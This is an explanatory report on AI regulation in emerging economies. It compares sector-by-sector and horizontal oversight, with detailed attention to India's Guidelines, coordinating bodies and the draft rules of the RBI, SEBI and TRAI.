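# Sector-by-sector and horizontal oversight of AI in emerging economies

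## What sector-by-sector and horizontal oversight mean

Governments supervise artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Under sectoral oversight, each industry's regulator oversees AI under its own law, so the central bank deals with AI in banks, the health regulator with AI in hospitals and the telecoms regulator with AI in phone networks. Under horizontal oversight, a single AI law applies across all or most sectors. In a hybrid regime, legislators pass a horizontal law, and existing sector regulators do most of the enforcing under a coordinator.

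India has so far relied on its sector regulators. The European Union passed a horizontal law, the AI Act, in 2024. A bill before Brazil's Congress would create a hybrid regime. Kenya and Indonesia have no general AI statute yet and have worked mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and roadmaps that carry no penalty of their own.

### A loan application under each regime

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants on their income and repayment history, and refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. The company that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider. The bank, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. The provider may have built another company's general-purpose model into the product to read bank statements or draft refusal letters, and that company is often abroad. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power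 Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that legislators adopted the term "general-purpose model" from the AI Act. The Act's definition covers models, such as large language models, that learn from very large amounts of data, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

Under sectoral oversight, the banking regulator uses the powers it already has over the bank. It can ask how the bank tested the score and order the bank to stop using it. It has much less power over the provider, which has no banking licence to revoke. If a phone company starts using the same score to make loans, a different regulator may be responsible, under a different law.

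A horizontal law sets duties according to what an AI system is used for. If legislators class credit scoring as a high-risk use, as the AI Act does for scoring individuals, the provider of a scoring system owes the same strict duties whether its customer is a bank, a phone company or a shop that sells on credit. The same language model can be part of a high-risk system when it helps to score borrowers but not when it writes the bank's advertising. In a hybrid regime, the duties would still come from the horizontal law, but the banking regulator would check the bank's compliance, and a coordinator would try to keep the banking and telecoms regulators interpreting the rules the same way.

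### Horizontal and vertical

Matt O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan described the choice early on in the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), written while the AI Act was still a draft. They called an approach horizontal if regulators create one comprehensive regulation for the many effects of AI, and vertical if policymakers write different regulations for different applications or types of AI. The European draft leaned horizontal. It sorted applications into four levels of risk, from uses it would ban to uses it would leave to voluntary measures. China leaned vertical, with one regulation for recommendation algorithms and another for "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes.

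O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan saw drawbacks to both approaches. One general law makes duties predictable and lets a government concentrate scarce resources on problems that recur across sectors, such as transparency and robustness. But it becomes outdated unless legislators can amend it, and it is only as strong as the standards bodies that fill in the technical detail, where industry has usually had the most influence. Narrow rules fit specific harms better, and governments can adopt them sooner. But agencies that do not coordinate will each develop the same tools, and a sector regulator without money or technical staff will be outmatched by the firms it supervises.

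"Vertical" in this sense differs slightly from "sectoral". China's rules on recommendation algorithms apply to news feeds, online prices and the dispatch of delivery workers, a range that no single industry regulator covers. Schwab and colleagues make a distinction that fits the Indian case better. They class an instrument as horizontal if its provisions apply to AI itself, in any field, and as sectoral if it governs one field of activity and includes provisions on AI. They classify each instrument by its subject, so a sector regulator can issue a horizontal one.

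### Three choices that people run together

People debating sectoral and horizontal oversight tend to mix up three decisions that a government can make separately: how many sets of rules to write, how many bodies should enforce them, and whether anyone should coordinate those bodies.

The combinations vary. The bill that Kenya's Senate considered in 2026 paired one set of rules with a new AI commissioner to enforce them. Brazil's bill also has one set of rules but would leave much of the enforcement to existing regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority. China has several sets of rules, and one agency, the Cyberspace Administration, leads on most of them. The United Kingdom relies on its existing sector regulators, while South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, according to the eight-jurisdiction comparison in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

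India shows why coordination should be treated as a separate question, because it has many rulebooks, many enforcers and a coordinating group that does not include the enforcers. On 13 April 2026 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced that group, the AI Governance and Economic Group, which is made up of ministers, senior officials and advisers. According to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the central bank, the securities regulator, the telecoms regulator, the competition commission and the data protection board are not members.

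Distinguishing the three also helps in judging the arguments. A hospital that objects to answering to two inspectors is complaining about the number of enforcers. Having a single enforcer could resolve that complaint, whether there is one rulebook or ten. But changing the inspector would not satisfy a doctor who says that general AI duties make no sense in a clinic, because that objection is to the rules.

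### Every country mixes them

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan concluded that neither approach is fully sufficient on its own, and later developments support this. Sector law takes precedence over the EU's horizontal law in some areas. The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 cut the number of AI Act duties that apply to machinery and allow the European Commission to limit others where sector law already contains equivalent requirements, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). South Korea's statute contains no channel for reporting serious incidents, and Schwab and colleagues found the country's only such provision in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

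Countries classed as sectoral also mix the two approaches. India's data protection Act applies across industries, and so do the rules on labelling AI-generated content that online platforms have had to follow since February 2026. In Brazil, Congress is still debating a horizontal law, but sector bodies have already made their own rules. The telecoms regulator has required operators to follow eight principles on AI, and the medical council has required that physicians keep the final say over diagnosis, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

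The closest thing to a count comes from Schwab and colleagues, who found 101 instruments with a bearing on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. Of these, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 coded provisions. Although most of the instruments cover more than one sector, close to four in five of the 144 public bodies with some role in governing these models existed before they took on that role. Even governments that write rules for AI in general mostly assign them to organisations they set up for other purposes. The count probably understates how much sector regulators do, because it leaves out Indonesia and rules on narrower AI, such as ordinary credit scores.

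### What is different in emerging economies

Most of this debate began in places that have large AI developers or a market too important for those developers to leave. Emerging economies usually have neither. They import the most capable models, and Schwab and colleagues describe them as having to govern companies that they cannot license or tax. The same sample includes France and Germany because neither hosts a frontier developer, but both can rely on the EU's AI Act.

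Imported models also change which companies a law burdens. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) describes Kenya's AI sector as largely startups that operate on thin margins and adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. A startup that adapts a foreign model and sells the result is the provider of that product. Strict duties on providers may therefore fall on a small firm in Nairobi without reaching the foreign developer that made most of the important decisions about the underlying model.

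People who can test AI systems are scarce, and regulators compete for them with companies that pay more. Supporters of a horizontal law say that a country with few specialists should put them in one agency. Supporters of sectoral oversight answer that a new agency would have to learn banking and medicine from scratch, whereas the central bank already has examiners who know how loan portfolios fail.

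The state is a large user of AI in welfare, policing, courts and digital public services, but a banking or telecoms regulator ordinarily has no authority over a welfare ministry. For this reason, Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. The Indian group that coordinates AI policy also has conflicting roles. It is responsible for sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" and for drawing up a ten-year deployment roadmap, so the same officials promote the technology and weigh its risks.

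Data protection authorities seem well placed to fill the gaps, because every sector handles personal data. But in some emerging economies they are still learning to do their existing job, and overseeing AI would add a second large task. Several European authorities date from the 1970s, whereas Brazil's, the ANPD, began work only in 2020. Kenya passed its data protection law in 2019 and Indonesia in 2022. India's data protection Act and Rules take effect in stages up to 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

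### Where the five stand in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Legal force | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025), plus sector rules | Guidelines are soft law; data protection, online content and some sector rules bind | Sector regulators; MeitY for online platforms | No AI statute; consultation paper on AI regulation overdue |
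| European Union | AI Act (2024), with amendments of July 2026 | Binding | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | None until enactment; some sector rules already bind | Sector regulators; ANPD would coordinate | Senate approved it in December 2024; still before the Chamber of Deputies |
| Kenya | National AI strategy (2025); Data Protection Act (2019) | Strategy is soft law; the Act binds | Data protection commissioner | Senate committee rejected the AI Bill in October 2026 |
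| Indonesia | Electronic transactions law; data protection law (2022) | Binding, but neither is specific to AI | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | AI roadmap and ethics rules still in preparation |

India's entry is the most likely to change. Earlier in 2026 the government held that the country did not yet need a cross-sector law, but by April its coordinating group was preparing to press for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). On 23 October he went further, saying that AI's risks now warrant a law, which was a change of position (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper had still not appeared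 on 6 December, a delay MeitY attributed to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). Sectoral oversight has meanwhile kept growing. The telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October (discussed in Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026).

Elsewhere, planned AI laws have been delayed. Lins (2026) reported in June, in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, that the president of Brazil's Chamber had agreed to a floor vote on 27 May but then postponed it to seek a deal with the Senate. The election year also made passage harder. In July, Indonesia's government was planning a presidential regulation, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). At the end of October, its deputy minister for digital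 affairs, Nezar Patria, still wanted to map developments first to avoid an overly burdensome approach, as quoted in Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

The EU has also delayed its duties for uses such as credit scoring. They were due in August 2026, but legislators moved them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A bank's loan-scoring system therefore does not yet face a horizontal law's high-risk duties in any of the five jurisdictions. The comparison is largely between designs, and the limited record of enforcement comes mostly from sector regulators.

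There are four competing approaches to overseeing AI. India has argued for relying on sector regulators, while the EU has argued for one law across sectors. Brazil's bill would create one law that existing regulators enforce under a coordinator. Kenya and Indonesia have in practice started with policy and left legislation for later.

Supporters of sector-by-sector and horizontal oversight disagree on four questions. The first is whether cross-sector harms, which extend beyond any single regulator's remit, go unaddressed unless some authority has residual competence, the power to act where no sector regulator can. The second is whether a government can regulate the foreign developers of general-purpose models at all. The third is how to handle overlapping duties when two regulators have authority over the same system. The fourth is whether the state has the regulatory capacity, meaning the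 staff, money, skill and legal powers, to enforce its rules.

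## The case for relying on sector regulators, as India makes it

India's government made its fullest case for sectoral oversight in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote it after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 comments. Most of the other members worked for ministries, the government's AI programme or the government think tank NITI Aayog. None came from a sector regulator, although the committee's central recommendation was to rely on those regulators.

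### Regulate the use and leave the technology alone

The committee compares AI to electricity, biotechnology and nuclear energy, which do good or harm depending on how people use them. One of its examples is software that reads medical scans. A hospital can use it to find disease, but a clinic can also use it to determine the sex of a foetus, which Indian law forbids because some families abort girls. Ravindran and colleagues therefore want the government to review the Act on prenatal diagnosis with AI in mind. A general rule on image-reading software would probably not mention foetal sex, whereas the officials who enforce that Act already inspect the clinics.

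Knowing a field also helps a regulator choose safeguards. The committee generally wants a person to check an AI system's output at critical points. It makes an exception for high-speed trading, which moves too fast for anyone to review, and suggests circuit breakers and automated limits instead. A securities regulator can write that exception into its rules without working out what it would mean for hospitals. So the committee would let each regulator choose its own instrument, from an industry code to a binding rule, as long as it picks the least burdensome one that achieves the aim. The committee took its seven guiding principles from a group at the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, which had written them for finance a few months earlier.

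The committee also worries about the burden of regulation. It wants AI to spread in farming, schools and public health, where adoption lags, and advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the policy similarly in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, saying that whenever there is a trade-off, "we consciously tilt towards innovation", unlike Europe. These statements describe India's priorities but do not establish how much a horizontal law would slow adoption.

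### Wait for evidence, then amend

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws already cover many of the harms. Its annex matches harms to statutes. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake breaks the criminal code and the Information Technology Act. A company that exaggerates the reliability of its AI service breaks consumer law.

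Other entries in the annex are weaker. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the committee lists four statutes, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes. To rely on this list, a rejected applicant has to be covered by one of these laws.

Where existing law falls short, the committee wants the government to identify the gap and amend the law. The Information Technology Act of 2000 has such a gap. Section 79 protects "intermediaries", which include search engines and cyber cafes, from liability for what other people post, provided they do not modify it. A chatbot composes its own text, so its provider probably cannot claim this protection, but the Act does not specify what duties the provider has. Ravindran and colleagues recommend amending the Act to define the roles of developers, deployers and users. They also favour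 graded liability, based on what each company did, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took.

The committee's answer to fast-moving technology is to postpone binding rules until officials know what they should contain. Companies would first adopt voluntary codes, standards and audits. They would also report AI failures to a national database, without the threat of penalties, and sector regulators could keep local databases in a common format. Officials would study the reports to learn which harms are common in India, and could then turn some voluntary measures into requirements for sector regulators to enforce. The action plan has three stages:

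- **Short term:** set up the institutions, search for legal gaps and publish a circular listing the laws that apply to AI.
- **Medium term:** amend laws and start running the incident database.
- **Long term:** adopt new laws for emerging risks.

Statutory definitions of AI systems may no longer fit after a few years, and India's plan avoids this problem. But regulators would wait for evidence of harm that companies have little reason to volunteer. The database meant to supply that evidence also comes only in the second stage, so for the first few years officials would be judging whether a law is needed without it.

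The government's Press Information Bureau conceded in its summary of the policy, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, that it is unclear how liability is divided among developers, deployers and users, and that people often lack an effective way to complain.

The committee hopes to reduce the need for enforcement by building legal requirements into the technology itself, which Indian officials call a "techno-legal" approach. Its example is a data-sharing system, first used in finance, that stores a person's permission as a digital token and moves data only as the token allows. The committee suggests a version for training AI models, so that developers could use personal data only on recorded terms. It acknowledges that the privacy tools involved can make models perform worse, and that controls on training data have little effect on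 what a model does afterwards.

### The general laws beneath the sector rules

A bank in India that scores loan applicants answers to the RBI, its sector regulator, and to several authorities whose powers have nothing to do with banking.

| Law | How it applies to AI | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| IT Act (2000) and its rules | Online fraud by impersonation; duties of platforms; labels on synthetic media | MeitY, police and courts |
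| Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | Consent and limits on purpose when a company uses personal data in AI | Data Protection Board |
| Consumer Protection Act (2019) | Misleading claims about AI products; mis-selling by AI systems | Central Consumer Protection Authority |
| Criminal code (2023) | Forgery, defamation and cheating by impersonation | Police and courts |
| Cybersecurity directions (2022) | Incident reports within six hours, including for AI systems | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team |

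These laws apply to every industry, so India's arrangement is less sectoral than it is reputed to be. Most cover AI only because they cover everything digital or everything sold. The exception is the 2026 amendment to the IT Act's rules, which MeitY wrote specifically for AI-generated media.

The amendment took effect on 20 February 2026. It introduced the category of "synthetically generated information" and, as Nadkarni explains, obliged platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content. According to an interview published by LexisNexis, the new rules also cut the time platforms have to take down any unlawful content, AI-generated or not, from 24–36 hours to two or three hours. MeitY has since proposed stricter labels that would stay visible throughout a video, and permanent identifiers that trace content to the system that made it. The Editors Guild of India called for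 the "unconditional withdrawal" of the proposals, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of censorship.

These rules are good evidence for the government's claim that existing law can adapt. Consultation began in October 2025, and the rules were binding about four months later. The EU's high-risk duties, by comparison, will start about three years after it adopted the AI Act. The EU's duties are more ambitious, though, since testing a credit model for bias is much harder than labelling a video. The same flexibility lets a ministry change the rules on speech quickly, without a vote on a new Act, which worries the press bodies.

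Amending an Act of Parliament takes longer, and copyright is the best test so far. The committee on the Guidelines left the question of training AI on copyrighted work to another committee, which the industry department had set up in April 2025. That committee finished a first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had still not prepared it by October 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). Delays like this weaken the case for targeted amendments as an alternative to an AI law.

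Courts have filled some of the gaps. In April 2026 the Bombay High Court said it would order the removal of deepfake videos and voice clones of the actor Kartik Aaryan, and days later the Delhi High Court protected the actor Allu Arjun's name, image and voice. Nadkarni reads the rulings as a sign that judges are comfortable applying existing law to AI. Both claimants are film stars, though, and Aaryan was seeking 150 million rupees in damages. A schoolgirl whose classmates fake an image of her is protected by the same laws, but she is much less likely to bring a case to a High Court.

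### The coordinating bodies

Ravindran and colleagues thought sector regulators would need support, because AI cuts across sectors, regulatory capacity is limited and India has no lead regulator for new technologies. They proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group under the government's principal scientific adviser, with members including the RBI, the telecoms regulator and several other regulators.

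MeitY set up a different group from the one the committee had suggested. Its order of 13 April, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), makes the IT minister the chair and the scientific adviser an ordinary member. The group's ten members include the chief economic adviser and the head of the economic affairs department, but not the sector regulators or the home and foreign ministries, which the committee had suggested.

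The economists' presence reflects a second proposal that MeitY merged with the first. In January 2026 the government's annual Economic Survey had called for an "AI Economic Council" to control the pace of adoption and protect jobs, according to The Pioneer's *AI Economic Council to calibrate adoption pace*. The first part of AIGEG's mandate, taken almost word for word from the Guidelines, is to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, oversee issues that cross sectors, and study new risks and gaps in the law. The second part follows the Survey and includes a ten-year plan for AI deployment and an assessment of which jobs and regions will be hit hardest.

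MeitY gives AIGEG four readiness criteria for sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer": whether the data exist, whether people have the skills, whether the legal framework is in place, and whether the labour market can adjust. The severity of possible harm is not a separate criterion, so these classes differ from the EU's similar-looking risk levels. They also have no legal force of their own, and nothing in the order stops a company from selling a product that AIGEG has put under "defer". AIGEG can issue guidelines, but its mandate includes no power to fine a company or overrule a regulator.

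The regulators' absence from AIGEG caused public debate. The government says on the website of its AI programme, IndiaAI, that AIGEG handles matters that cut across domains while individual regulators keep their own roles. This argument has some merit, because a central bank would be less independent if it took instructions from the minister who chairs the group. But the arrangement leaves the regulators who carry out India's sectoral policy without a seat on its main coordinating body.

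Two other bodies advise AIGEG:

- **The Technology and Policy Expert Committee.** MeitY's top civil servant chairs it. According to Nadkarni, the members include three industry associations and academics such as Ravindran.
- **The AI Safety Institute.** The Guidelines give it the job of testing systems, drafting standards and advising regulators, who keep the power to enforce. Vaishnaw described it as a "virtual network" in Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

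### Dissent inside the government

Parts of the Indian state have never fully accepted the case for relying on sector regulators. In 2023 the telecoms regulator, TRAI, proposed a statutory authority for AI. This counts against the argument that sector regulators are enough, because TRAI is one itself. The government did not adopt the proposal. Two years later the Guidelines committee instead recommended a coordinating group with a seat for TRAI, but MeitY then left that seat out.

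The Economic Survey of January 2026 also departed from the Guidelines. The government's economists agreed that regulation should be phased and based on risk, but they wanted it to develop alongside deployment and "not after it" (quoted in The Week, *Economic Survey 2025–26*, 2026). They also warned that AI was developing much faster than the laws meant to regulate it (reported in Agarwal, *Eco Survey suggests AI Economic Council for India*, 2026). They compared AI to nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, where the state needs "constraining" institutions as well as enabling ones, and wanted safety evaluations that anticipate harm (reported in Deccan Herald). The Guidelines also compare AI to nuclear energy, but to argue that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself. The economists' comparison points towards regulating AI developers directly, because governments license reactors and approve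 drugs before anyone uses them.

By the end of April, AIGEG itself seemed to be moving that way. The single legal framework that officials described to Aryan would cover developers of large and small language models as well as chatbots, and would apply to any company offering AI tools in India, including foreign ones. One official said the rules for internet companies were not enough because AI "presents a different set of challenges". The officials were unnamed and AIGEG was only two weeks old, so the report is better evidence of what they wanted than of settled policy. Their framework would still depart from the Guidelines, because it would regulate companies for making AI, whatever their customers used it for.

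### From "not needed" to a promised law

The government's public position had already shifted several times. In April 2023 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI (Business Standard, 2023). In December 2024 he was "open to the idea" if there was enough consensus (The Pioneer, *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology*, 2024). In October 2025 he told an audience in Delhi that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" (NDTV, 2025). On 19 December 2025, six weeks after the Guidelines came out, the government told the upper house of Parliament that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators and did not need a single law across sectors at that stage (EconoTimes).

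The change became visible in the summer of 2026, well before the October announcements. In June Vaishnaw said there was "a requirement for a new law" because Parliament had passed the IT Act in 2000 for a very different world (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*). On 3 July S. Krishnan, the civil servant who heads MeitY and wrote the foreword to the Guidelines, told reporters that "the time is getting right" to look at regulating AI (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He argued that the old approach had worked for the first problems, such as deepfakes, because the ministry could write new rules under existing laws, but that new threats might need a new law.

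The consultation paper that Vaishnaw promised on 8 October was to focus on safety, and he named deepfakes and cyberattacks among the dangers. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), he repeated that a law alone could not regulate AI, called again for a techno-legal approach, and expected industry to take on "a bulk of these regulations". On 23 October, at this year's edition of the same Delhi conference, he said that the risks warranted a law. He listed banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had changed his mind.

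This was a smaller reversal than it looks, because the Guidelines had said only that India did not need a separate law "at this stage", and their action plan already included new laws in the long term. The timing changed, and officials no longer thought they could wait for evidence. They cited deepfakes, cyberattacks and an IT Act written for an earlier internet, which are problems that no industry regulator is responsible for. None of them complained that the RBI was failing to supervise banks' AI or that health officials lacked the expertise to do their jobs. A law confined to the problems they cited could leave the sector regulators' work much as it is, but one that set duties for AI in banks and hospitals would break with the Guidelines. Vaishnaw's remarks are compatible with either.

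The consultation paper should make the choice clearer, but on 6 December it was about a month overdue. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption. For now, the Guidelines of November 2025 remain the government's working policy, including the judgement that India does not need the law that its IT minister has since promised.

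## What India's sector regulators have required

In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that India's new AI Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the Guidelines are soft law, so any restriction on a high-risk system must come from a sector regulator or a general law. The case for sector-by-sector oversight therefore depends heavily on what the regulators have written.

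### The Reserve Bank of India

Of India's sector regulators, the RBI has written the most about AI. Indian Cooperative's *RBI Proposes AI and Model Risk Management Norms for Co-op Banks* (2026) traces this work to August 2024, when the RBI published a draft on the models that lenders use in credit. Mondaq's *RBI's Move Toward Ethical and Responsible AI in Financial Sector* reports that the RBI set up a committee in December 2024 to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. The committee's report of August 2025 contains seven principles and 26 recommendations. Omkar (2026) writes in *India's Multi‑Layered, Decentralised, And Principle‑Driven AI Governance Framework* that the framework applies to banks, other lenders and fintech companies. However, the committee's report does not bind any of them until the RBI acts on it.

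The RBI published draft model-risk guidance in June 2026 and issued the final version on 3 December, as reported in EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The guidance covers 11 kinds of institution, including foreign banks, credit bureaus and rural co-operative banks. It replaces a 2002 chapter on credit risk models.

The June draft of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI)'s *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) defines a model broadly, as a system that turns data into results that affect decisions. Even a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set interest rates. This definition let the RBI write most of the duties without deciding what counts as AI, and add others specifically for AI models.

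Take a bank that buys a loan-scoring system from an outside provider. Under the draft, the bank should:

1. Investigate the provider, the method and the data before buying. The contract should give the bank enough documentation to test the model, and give both the bank and its supervisor the right to audit it.
2. Put the model in a risk tier. The tier depends on how much the model matters to the bank and its customers, how hard it is to understand and, for AI, how much autonomy it has. A simple model that decides most loans should still rank high.
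3. Have people who neither built the model nor use it test it independently, even if the provider supplies a certificate. For AI models, the bank should also test for bias, unusual inputs and deliberate manipulation.
4. Get approval from the board's risk committee if the model is in the top tier.
5. Monitor the model in use, review its tier at least once a year, and make sure that staff can override it or switch it off.

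If the provider will not disclose enough about an AI model, the bank should offset the risk, for example by limiting what it uses the model for. EconoTimes reports that the final text includes the independent testing, the committee approval and the power to switch a system off, so the main structure did not change after the consultation.

The draft guidance has little legal force. It expresses almost every duty with "should" and has no penalty clause, and the RBI's binding Directions prevail where the two conflict. Bank examiners can still ask why a bank has not followed the guidance, and few banks would want a dispute with the regulator that licenses them. But if a bank tests its loan model badly and breaks no other rule, the guidance gives the RBI no basis for a fine. According to EconoTimes, the RBI has said that further AI requirements may follow, without giving a timetable.

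The draft is also much more detailed about the bank's risks than about the borrower's rights. In announcing it, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) said that weak controls could expose regulated entities to financial, operational, compliance and reputational risks. A summary by the industry body DSCI, *RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), overstates the draft when it lists "mandatory customer disclosures when AI drives financial decisions". Under the draft, a bank should tell customers when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and let them switch to a person. An applicant whose file a model scores in the background is not interacting with it, and the draft includes no specific right to learn that a model was involved or why it gave a low score.

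One sentence of the Reserve Bank of India's draft goes much further, saying that a regulated entity "should not use any model that harms consumer". The draft does not define harm. Every credit model turns down some people who would have repaid, so examiners would have to decide what counts as harm.

### The securities regulator

In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) amended its regulations to make a regulated firm that uses AI responsible for the privacy and security of investors' data, for the output it relies on, and for compliance with the law. This applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it, so a stockbroker cannot blame a software vendor for a bad recommendation. SEBI can enforce the rule with its ordinary sanctions, including fines and suspension of a firm's registration.

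The rule establishes who is accountable to SEBI, but it does not specify how a firm should test a tool, when a person should check it or which uses are too risky. SEBI's consultation paper of June 2025 was meant to fill some of these gaps. Omkar cites it for three of SEBI's requirements: telling clients about the use of AI, keeping technical documentation, and adding controls so that the output complies with conduct rules. Because their source is a consultation paper, these are proposals as general duties. Investment advisers and research analysts, however, already had to disclose their use of AI to clients under their own regulations.

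SEBI has not finished the fuller rules and was still preparing guidelines on 21 November 2026, 17 months after the consultation paper, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026). In a speech on 28 October, its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said SEBI was working to apply a supervisory toolkit from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, to help it develop an "agile" framework for AI. He also said SEBI might develop its own AI model for the securities market because of concerns about the confidentiality and availability of frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Sebi exploring India-specific AI model for securities market oversight* (2026).

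Business Today asks who pays when an algorithm gives an investor the wrong advice. The 2025 rule makes the firm responsible for the algorithm's output, but does not set out how an investor who lost money would prove that the algorithm was at fault or claim compensation.

### The telecoms regulator's draft, step by step

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed a national AI authority in 2023, but the proposal was not adopted. On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft AI guidelines for its own sector. It said it wanted telecoms companies to apply the national Guidelines consistently, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

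TRAI's draft would cover licensed telecoms operators and companies authorised to build or run networks, if they use or plan to use AI in their networks or services. EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the duties.

A mobile operator that buys a system to shift network capacity between areas as demand changes would need a board-approved AI policy, which it would have to review at least once each financial year. Under the policy, it would class each system as high, medium or low risk based on the system's importance to the network, its financial and operational effects, and its effects on consumers. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, suggests that traffic management could be high-risk, because one wrong decision could disrupt mobile service across an area, and that a chatbot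 for routine questions might rank lower. Because operators would classify their own systems, two companies could put the same product in different classes. In the EU, by contrast, legislators listed the high-risk uses in the AI Act.

The operator would then have to assess whether the system works, whether it conforms to requirements and what effects it could have, both before using it and before modifying it. A designated officer would have to approve every AI system before use, including low-risk ones. This officer works for the operator, and EconoTimes describes no step at which TRAI itself gives approval. Internal approval is much less burdensome than a licence and fits the national Guidelines' advice to avoid mandatory approvals by the state, but it leaves the decision to someone whose employer may want to use the system quickly. A committee under a senior executive would also review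 the company's AI systems at least once a year.

Suppose the system misjudges the crowd at a festival, and a town loses mobile service for two hours. The operator would be accountable even if a vendor built the system. It would have to record and investigate the outage, as it would any AI incident, and classify its severity as critical, high, moderate or low. Only critical and high-severity incidents would have to be reported to TRAI. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* points out that TRAI has not yet defined these levels or set reporting deadlines. Until it does, reporting, the most important duty in the draft, will depend on each company's judgement, so one operator could rate the outage moderate and not report it while another reports it within the hour.

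Operators would also keep two central databases, one for incidents and one for consumer complaints about harm from AI. The complaints database matters because engineers would not recognize many failures as incidents. Free Press Journal notes that Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel, two of the largest operators, already use AI to identify customers and prevent fraud. If a fraud filter wrongly blocked a few hundred customers, the network team might see nothing unusual, and complaints might be the only sign of a problem.

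Mandatory reporting would go further than both the voluntary database in the national Guidelines and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) draft. Under the RBI's draft, reports of breaches go to a bank's own risk committee, and the bank has no separate duty to tell the RBI that a model has failed. TRAI could therefore learn about failures across its whole industry, whereas the RBI would have to inspect banks or ask for the information.

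TRAI's draft is not currently binding. TRAI took comments until 27 November and has set no date for a decision. It has called the document "guidelines", although it can also make binding regulations. EconoTimes and Free Press Journal mention no penalty in the draft, and EconoTimes reports that TRAI did not estimate the cost of compliance.

TRAI's draft and the RBI's both call for a board-approved policy, risk tiers, testing before use, human oversight and full responsibility for bought-in systems. Their criteria for assigning a tier are also close. The RBI lists a model's significance to business processes, its financial and operational impact and its implications for consumers, and TRAI's list is nearly the same, with networks and telecoms services in place of business processes. This overlap weakens one argument for sectoral oversight, that regulators who know their industry will write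 rules that fit it, because a legislator could have written these requirements once for both of these very different industries. Industry knowledge is clearer in other provisions, such as the RBI's requirements on validating models, and TRAI may show more of its own when it defines a critical incident.

### Insurance, health care and medical devices

Omkar's overview includes no AI-specific rule from the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI). Omkar lists IRDAI's guidelines on information and cyber security, which insurers and intermediaries must follow, and argues that they have direct implications for AI in underwriting, claims and fraud detection. They do, but they address only some of the risks, because an insurer can protect a pricing model from hackers and still charge one group of customers too much.

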